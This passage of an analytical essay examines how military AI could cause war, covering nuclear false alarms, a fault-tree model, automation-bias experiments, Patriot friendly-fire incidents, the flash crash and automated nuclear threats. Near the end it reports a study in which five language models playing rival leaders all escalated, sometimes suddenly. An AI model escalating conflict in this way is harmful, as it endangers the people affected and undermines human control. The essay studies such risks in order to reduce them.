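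Confidence scores can add to the problem. Developers who have few examples of missiles might train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects. A score of 99% can be accurate for that mix, where it means that a missile is 99 times as likely as a harmless object to produce the signal. But if only one signal in 100,000 comes from a missile once the classifier is in service, the chance that this one does is about 0.1%. An officer with only ten minutes is unlikely to correct the score for this, so the developers have to build the correction in, which requires a fair idea of how rare attacks are.

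### The alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The false data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected anything, and ended the alert within minutes.

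The displays showed incoming missiles again on 3 June 1980, but the numbers kept changing for no apparent reason. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded from the erratic numbers and the lack of sensor reports that there was no attack. The false warning recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty computer chip, which had put wrong digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

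On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more because sunlight reflecting off high cloud had triggered its sensors. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not know the cause, but he reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing.

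On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. It was a scientific rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The alarm ended after several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a false warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear launch. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to ordering one.

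Only the 1983 alarm was a classification error, the kind a better classifier could prevent. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked, and the fault occurred later in the warning chain. In 1995 the radar crews correctly detected a rocket but had not received a message from Oslo about the launch.

How the alarms ended also matters for AI. The American officers could bypass the faulty display and ask the sensor stations. An AI system that merged all the data into one picture could prevent such checks unless its designers deliberately preserved them. Petrov relied partly on a judgement about how a government would begin a nuclear war, which infrared data do not show.

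These cases are too few to show that human checks are reliable. If people missed one in five such alarms, they would still have a 41% chance of catching four in a row.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power stations. The top of the tree shows the outcome to avoid, a launch in response to a mistaken indication of attack. The levels below show the events and conditions that could lead to that launch. An OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough, and an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold.

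In this tree, the path to war can start with an alarm that two types of sensor confirm or, during a crisis, with a single-sensor alarm that operators cannot resolve in time. It can also start with a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country, though in the model this is much less likely to cause a war than ordinary false alarms are. A confirmed alarm leads to war only if officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference and a leader then decides to launch.

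The model treats alarms as Poisson processes, meaning that they occur independently of each other at a constant average rate. Rates add together at an OR gate, while an AND gate multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition. If alarms of type i occur xᵢ times a year, and the conditions for war have probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the yearly rate of inadvertent war is

x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

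and the probability of at least one such war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

If operators need y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). If the average were five minutes, for example, about 14% of alarms would still be unresolved after 10 minutes and fewer than 2% after 20.

Barrett and colleagues took their alarm rates from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences and zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences a year. They assumed that a US-Russian crisis would last 13 to 30 days and set its most likely frequency at one in 50 years. They then ran the model 10,000 times under each of two assumptions, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges. The first assumption was that leaders might believe an alarm at any time, and the second was that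 they would believe one only in a crisis. The results below are annual probabilities from the June 2013 preprint.

| Result | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries credibly keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
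| Median if both countries lower their alert levels half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The range is very wide, and the weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch on a false alarm. Since no leader has ever done so, Barrett and colleagues assume that every launch probability was equally likely beforehand and update on the alarms that passed without a launch. After n such alarms, this gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). If 1995 is the only alarm that counts, the average is one in three, which seems far too high for Yeltsin's decision. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's shortcomings may be most obvious here and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

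History provides only a loose check on the model's estimates. Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting, at the 95% level, a best estimate above 8% a year, and all the model's means and medians are well below that. The estimates could also be too low. The tree leaves out many ways the system could fail, NORAD stopped publishing false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, and relations between Russia and the United States are much worse than in 2013.

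The model's structure is more useful than its totals because it shows where AI would affect the risk. A good classifier could reduce the number of alarms and the time needed to resolve each one, but if officers trusted it too much, it could also raise the probability that they promote a false alarm. In the model's sensitivity test, a cut in false alarms reduces the risk of war by a smaller proportion. This happens because fewer past alarms leave less evidence that officers refuse to promote them, which raises the estimated probability of promotion. The test does not measure whether officers become complacent, which experiments can at least begin to test.

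### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

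People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants who got every practice round of the task right switched after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible, so these percentages can't be used as the operators' failure rate in the base-rate example.

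Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did count errors in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Across all of these rounds in which the AI contradicted their first answer, including those in which it was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

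Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Another possible explanation is skill at the task. The cadets got 77% correct in practice and the civilians got 52%, when guessing would have scored 50%. The statistical adjustment deals with some of these differences, but the groups differ in so many ways that comparing them gives only weak evidence that the training explains the gap.

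Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. In *AI for Military Support* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The study also found that explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

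Whether aversion to AI makes nuclear warning safer depends on what the AI reports. Aversion would make officers doubt a false alarm from the AI, but if the AI correctly reports that an alarm is false, an officer who distrusts it may pass the alarm upwards anyway. Something like this happened in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Over-reliance has also killed people. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries, whose crews routinely defaulted to automated settings, contributed to three deaths.

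The experimental error rates are hard to apply to a warning centre. The AI in these studies was often wrong, while a warning system would be right almost all the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. That suggests 8.3% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the cadets worked alone for a few seconds with nothing at stake, whereas warning officers work in teams and can consult procedures and other sensors. The experimental design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

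Wargames with more senior players have mostly addressed other questions. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years of national security experience. The simulations varied what players knew about a rival's AI, so they tested reactions to an adversary's technology rather than trust in one's own. A prototype simulation from the European Leadership Network (2026) came closer, because it covered nuclear decision-making with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. It was part of a workshop on how human and machine biases interact, and it did not measure how many false alarms get past trained officers. Studies that put language models in charge of simulated crises leave out the human check.

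### When better sensing helps

Supporters of AI in early warning can reply that most of these dangers already exist and that better sensing would reduce them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it could extend the time for decisions. Agahi writes that, besides filtering out false missile tracks, AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. The infrared comparison might have spared Petrov his decision, and a similar search for anomalies in the link between sensors and displays might have exposed the faulty chip of 1980.

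This reply is right if three conditions hold. False alarms have to fall by more than human checking weakens, as in the arithmetic above. The AI has to make different mistakes from the sensors and software already in use, or its agreement with them adds little. And the minutes it saves have to go to the people checking the alarm. A government could instead use them to launch faster, and if it let forces respond automatically, no human check would remain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) warned that assumptions behind the use of AI in nuclear command, such as that it enhances stability, remained untested.

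Even an excellent classifier would not prevent every false alarm. In the 1995 false alarm, it would have correctly confirmed that a rocket was in the air. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context the system may lack. She treats the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, as a warning from conventional warfare about unverified intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which US forces used AI to identify targets. If the underlying intelligence was at fault, more accurate software would not have prevented the strike.

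AI in early warning is therefore best justified as an extra check that can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise one by itself. It could then remove false alarms without adding any, but it might also cast doubt on a warning of a real attack. A country with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate that risk more easily than one that thinks it must launch within minutes.

### Fail-safe reviews

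The main proposal for checking whether a particular country's system meets these conditions is the *fail-safe review*, a periodic and independent examination of a state's nuclear weapons systems for ways in which accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use could occur. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that a government can carry one out without negotiating with anyone. Congress required an American review in 2022, and lawmakers received a briefing after it ended in 2024. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that since 2023 the organisation has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, a list that does not include Russia, the other country in the fault tree.

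In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. It argued that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgement remains central, but that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also doubted that keeping a human in the loop is enough, since people may depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do anything else. The experiments partly support that doubt, because they show that a person's presence does not guarantee a good check.

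The history of false alarms suggests that such a review should check whether officers can reach the sensor stations without going through the AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that warning systems should still work if the AI fails or becomes unavailable. Reviewers could also plant false alarms in exercises and measure how often officers catch them, which would replace the guesses of 1% and 20% with data. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, since a training scenario in the live system caused the 1979 false alarm.

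War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes going further by setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at civil nuclear plants. Governments would then have to compare, for instance, the benefit of a better classifier with that of a longer decision time. But it would be very hard to verify that the risk was below the limit. Showing from experience alone that it is below one in a million a year, with 95% confidence, would take about three million years without an accident. Regulators would have to rely on models like the fault tree, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. Limits on measures that reviewers can test, such as the rate of false tracks or the share of planted alarms that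 officers miss, would be less ambitious but easier to enforce.

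## Accident: automated forces reacting to each other

A false warning of attack can come from one country's faulty software. Fighting can also start without a fault on either side if both have automated their defences. One side's defensive response triggers the other's, and the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. The best-documented accidents with automated weapons are simpler, because only one side's machines went wrong.

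### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies targets by radar and can fire with or without human approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reconstructs both cases. In late March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, which its operator gave.

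Crews then kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator switched it from standby to "ready" to prepare it. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the switch made it fire, and an interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor had homed in on that aircraft.

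The inquiries blamed different causes. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in what it believed was self-defence, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, described poor identification as an old problem that exercises had repeatedly exposed. It also found that the batteries had too much autonomy and could not combine their data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported. An internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", which is automation bias. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky.

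Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were operating, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between the aircraft and the batteries. If there were two million, one encounter in a million ended in a fatal error. Testing would be very unlikely to reveal an error that rare.

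The operators prevented neither shootdown, but Scharre argues that they still limited the harm, because they could stop the battery after the first mistake. He uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the rate of fire, the ammunition, the range and the time until a person can intervene. He compares what radar-hunting weapons could do if they all had the same flawed targeting software. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy, which searches for a radar on its own and crashes into it, can stay airborne for over two and a half hours, so it has more time to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A reusable drone that fired without approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Every copy of a weapon would also share its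 flaw, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

A third Patriot incident was closer to an exchange between two forces. The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot battery acting defensively locked its radar on to an American F-16, and the pilot responded in self-defense by firing at the radar and destroying it. Nobody died. Because the battery and the pilot belonged to the same armed forces, their commanders could sort out the mistake.

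### How two defensive rules can start a fight

Suppose Country A and Country B both patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. A's boats point a targeting radar at any craft that comes within 10 kilometres, in case they need to defend themselves. B's boats are programmed to treat a targeting radar as the last step before a missile launch, so they fire at its source. When a missile is fired at A's boats, they fire back at the boat that launched it and at any others near enough to join in. Each rule is defensible, and each country's boats pass all their tests. Neither country could have tested how the two sets of rules interact, because neither has the other's software.

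The size of the fight depends on how many further shots each shot provokes. If the average is k, the total after n rounds of response is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

If one shot starts an exchange and each shot triggers k more in the next round, then with k at 0.5 the total never reaches two shots, however long the exchange lasts. With k at 1.5, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out. At that higher value, if a round takes 20 seconds and officers need three minutes to understand the situation and stop it, the two sides fire about 113 shots over nine rounds. If officers need only one minute, the total is about eight. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether an exchange grows is a separate question from how far it gets before a person can act.

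### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes. According to the joint report that the US securities and futures regulators published that September, a fund company started a program at 2:32 in the afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and resells within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of that size would normally have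 taken several hours.

At 2:45 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at such prices.

Scharre notes that researchers and other parts of the government have disputed this account. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior futures regulator called him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. If so, someone who understood how the other programs would react helped set them off, as an enemy might in war. On either account, a program that responded only to trading volume was enough, so keeping military systems narrow rather than advanced would not prevent this kind of accident.

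The analogy with war fails in several ways, most of which suggest that war would be worse. An exchange can halt trading for everybody and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also attract buyers, who can slow the fall, while losses in battle may attract reinforcements, who can intensify the fighting. However, missiles take seconds or minutes to arrive, while automated trades take thousandths of a second, so armed forces would often have more time to react than the traders did. Circuit breakers also do not prevent every crash. On one day in August 2015, exchanges' rules triggered more than 1,000 trading halts.

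### What keeps an exchange going

A runaway exchange depends on speed, because slower machines give people time to ask what is happening. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human control, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". Militaries cannot always slow their systems down, because a large salvo could overwhelm human operators. For this reason, at least 30 countries had rocket and missile defences in 2016 that could fire without waiting for approval.

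This kind of accident also needs *tight coupling*, where one event leads to the next with no slack in between. A person who must approve each shot adds slack. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, finds and tracks targets automatically, but an operator confirms each target before the system fires. Scharre compares this operator to a market's circuit breaker. If A's officers had to approve each reply, they would decide whether to return fire after a mistaken shot by B.

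Slack is harder to preserve when a weapon loses contact with its operators. Scharre calls a weapon fail-safe if it would then attack only targets a person had already approved, fail-dangerous if it could also defend itself, and fail-deadly if it could attack new targets. He thinks limited self-defence might be justified, which is reasonable for one boat facing a human opponent. But the boats in the strait act only in self-defence, so two fail-dangerous fleets could still fight each other.

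Shared rules could reduce how many further shots each shot provokes. If A and B agreed that uncrewed boats would stay 15 kilometres apart, or that a targeting radar alone would not justify firing, the first step in the strait would not happen. But Breaking Defense describes a wargame convened by Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, who found that existing agreements at sea and in the air either require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as a permanent lookout, or cover only crewed craft.

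The last condition is that no outside body can halt the exchange. A government can partly compensate by limiting how many shots its own machines may fire before a person reauthorizes them. Because the loop needs both sides, a limit on one side is enough to break it, but that side would then be holding its fire while the enemy's last missiles were still arriving.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

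The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning rare but bound to happen eventually. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling spreads them before operators understand them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety devices had operated and the staff had reacted, but they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a relief valve was stuck open.

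High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents, through training, backups and constant attention to near misses. The US Navy's submarine force is a good example. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. That year the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict controls on design, materials and testing, and as of 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under it.

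The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many dangerous incidents and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, although the absence of accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour high-reliability theory. Backups sometimes created new dangers. In the 1960s the air force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or a communications link had failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have expected in an attack.

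High-reliability theory and Perrow's theory disagree less about clashes between automated forces than about submarines. The navy could learn from each dive, and everyone involved wanted the submarine to return. An armed force cannot rehearse against a rival's secret software, and the rival will be looking for ways to make that force's machines fail. Scharre also doubts that many countries and services could match SUBSAFE's standards, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have a far worse safety record. So even if high-reliability theory is right about submarines, it gives only limited reason to expect that automated forces will avoid accidents. Perrow's theory is limited too, because an accident that will happen "eventually" could happen next year or in 1,000 years.

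### Wargames and simulations

The closest thing to a test with automated forces on both sides is a RAND wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

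The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more credible, because it suggests that the government may be unable to back down. But it also removes room that people might have used to stop an exchange, at a time when the crisis makes one more likely. The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

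This is weak evidence about real weapons. RAND called the study exploratory, and a wargame's designers have to make assumptions about how future machines will behave. Experiments with language models use actual software, though not weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare. Those models are now several generations old, and they chose national policies rather than directing a boat's missiles.

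Some analysts think the concern is exaggerated. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* concludes that common fears about autonomy ignore how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process with its own checks, and that the real risk is low. But it measures that risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, and a good record on those would be weak evidence of how two hostile systems would interact. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes the research on automated platforms and escalation as divided, and says some of the pessimistic work is based on conceptual arguments rather than actual cases.

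### From a local clash to nuclear use

A clash between uncrewed boats would have to escalate through several more steps to become a nuclear war. The Patriot cases are strong evidence that an automated weapon can fire at the wrong target, the first step toward such a clash. A rapid exchange between two automated forces, the next step, is plausible, but the support for it comes from the flash crash, the wargame and reasoning like that about the strait.

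The governments would then have to widen the fighting once they knew about it, which is doubtful because leaders who have lost only machines have no deaths to avenge and strong reasons to stop. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame report, explains why they might not stop in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government that fears losing at machine speed may strike first, and one whose forces move faster than its diplomacy may have no time to negotiate. If one side pauses as a gesture of restraint, the other side's weapons might treat the pause as a chance to attack.

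Escalation to nuclear weapons is easiest to see where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030 in which NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO wants only to expel an invading army, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow might think it was about to lose its deterrent and use nuclear weapons while it still could. Russia's forces do share this equipment, but Moscow's reaction is conjecture. The scenario also starts from a large war, so it does not show that a clash between patrol boats would lead to nuclear use.

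A government could try to stop the chain of reactions by saying that its machines had made a mistake, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. Scharre makes this point about 1983, when Soviet officers could in principle have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles. They would have learned almost nothing from an American "no", since they would have expected it whether or not it was true. To be believed, a government has to do something that an attacker would avoid, such as pulling back its forces or handing over its weapons' records. Pulling back leaves it exposed if the other side keeps firing, and handing over the records reveals how its software works. The government may also not yet know what happened, as the unexplained F/A-18 shootdown suggests.

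Accidents are easier to explain in calmer conditions. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India admitted it two days later, and an Indian inquiry blamed officers who had not followed standard procedures. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The single missile was unarmed, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Dozens of missiles fired by accident during a standoff over a strait would be much harder to explain, and the government responsible might have minutes instead of days to do it.

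### Accident or structural risk?

Some analysts would classify such a clash as structural, because the harm comes from an interaction and neither side's system is defective. Under the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, the answer depends on how much A would be disadvantaged by adding a pause to its boats' software. If the disadvantage is small, one country's carelessness explains the clash, and "accident" is a fair description. If the pause would mean losing the fleet whenever B attacked in earnest, any government in A's position would probably leave it out. Such pressure already exists: Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) quotes the US secretary of war's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed". In the second case, the clash would count towards the attributable shares of both accident and structural risk, since either better-designed rules of engagement or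 less pressure to react instantly could have prevented it.

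## Misuse: deliberate coercion, seizure of power and provoked wars

Automated forces could start a war by accident, but people can also use military AI to do harm on purpose. Reliability does not prevent such misuse, because a well-tested weapon works as well for an aggressor as for anyone else. Four kinds of misuse could plausibly lead to catastrophe: a state could back its aggression with an automated nuclear threat, a faction could seize control of its own country, a government could kill civilians on a huge scale, or an outsider could trick two nuclear powers into fighting.

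### Threats that nobody can take back

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate. Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO fights back. If NATO does fight back, Russia's president still has to decide whether to launch, and a launch would risk Russia's destruction. NATO can see this in advance, so it has good reason to suspect a bluff.

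Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation could solve this problem for the aggressor. They compare the crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders have long been able to commit themselves in milder ways, such as making threats in public so that retreat is humiliating, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior officers launch. But somebody still has to choose to fire. A computer set to fire as soon as its sensors detect a NATO attack removes that choice, and the prospect of mutual destruction will not stop it unless someone has programmed it to.

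Suppose, for illustration, that NATO's governments thought a nuclear strike would be ten times as bad as losing Estonia. On a simple calculation, they should give way once they put the chance of a strike above 10%. If they saw a 5% chance that a president would carry out the threat and a 50% chance that a machine would, automating the decision would make an otherwise unsuccessful threat work.

NATO would also have to believe that the machine was on and had no hidden off switch. It would have good reason to suspect one, because the president would benefit from keeping it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that partial belief could be enough, and that a public test of the system might strengthen that belief.

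None of this requires advanced AI, since a fixed rule can connect a sensor to a launcher. A modern classifier would mainly give the aggressor more triggers to choose from. For example, it might recognise strike aircraft taking off, whereas the closest Soviet equivalent was designed to respond to a nuclear explosion.

### Perimeter, the Soviet precedent

That system was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which draws on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. Once officials had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in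 a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, the journalist David Hoffman says in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

Perimeter may even have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less need to fire on an uncertain warning. Soviet leaders kept it secret, partly because they feared the United States would try to disable it. According to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich considered this secrecy "utter stupidity", because a system for retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. In the early 1990s he cautiously described Perimeter to Bruce Blair, the American nuclear analyst, who made it public.

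Unlike the builders of Perimeter, an aggressor would have to advertise its system, set it to respond to conventional attacks and leave out the official in the bunker. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that a frightened government will automate much of its retaliation, but weaker evidence that any government would automate a threat in support of conquest.

### The experiment on British citizens and MPs

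Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he would decide on the launch himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on. An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), explains that the threat was kept smaller than a massive strike because people might have dismissed one as unbelievable from the start.

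The first study's wording stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this from the later studies because a real system might well include an override. The change made those studies a harder test.

| | Study 1, September 2023 | Study 2, February 2024 | Study 3, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 members of parliament (MPs) |
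| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO fights | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to fight anyway | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed fighting, against 10.9% | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation (p ≈ 0.02) |
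| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The MPs thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions but were less willing to fight when a machine was in charge. The simple calculation above can't explain this, because in it automation matters only by changing the chance of a strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine and wanted to avoid the worst case, or that backing down would have been easier to justify to voters in that case. Another possibility is that MPs who saw both versions guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research defending this design.

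Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a wider audience, that the automated threats "were more credible". That is true of the citizens but not of the MPs, whose views matter more in a crisis. The journal paper is more careful and concludes from the MPs' answers that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. Between 42% and 47% of the first group of citizens still supported fighting. Everyone in the experiment also learned from their own intelligence agencies that the machine was on, which a real government might never know for certain.

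The first study also tested for a backlash that might deter an aggressor. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, possibly because a nuclear threat from Russia, automated or not, had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

A government that removes the human decision also loses the officer who might catch a false alarm. In the earlier base-rate example, the warning system gave one false alarm in 1,000 days. If it controlled a missile throughout a 30-day crisis, it would have about a 3% chance of launching by mistake, compared with about 0.3% for the improved system, which gave a tenth as many false alarms. The real risk would probably be higher, because aircraft and missiles move more in a crisis, but a leader who expected to gain a country might accept it. The danger could also help the aggressor, since a target that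 fears an accident has another reason to give in. If the accident happened, the war would count towards the attributable shares of both misuse and accident.

### Soldiers who never refuse

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow to take power. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

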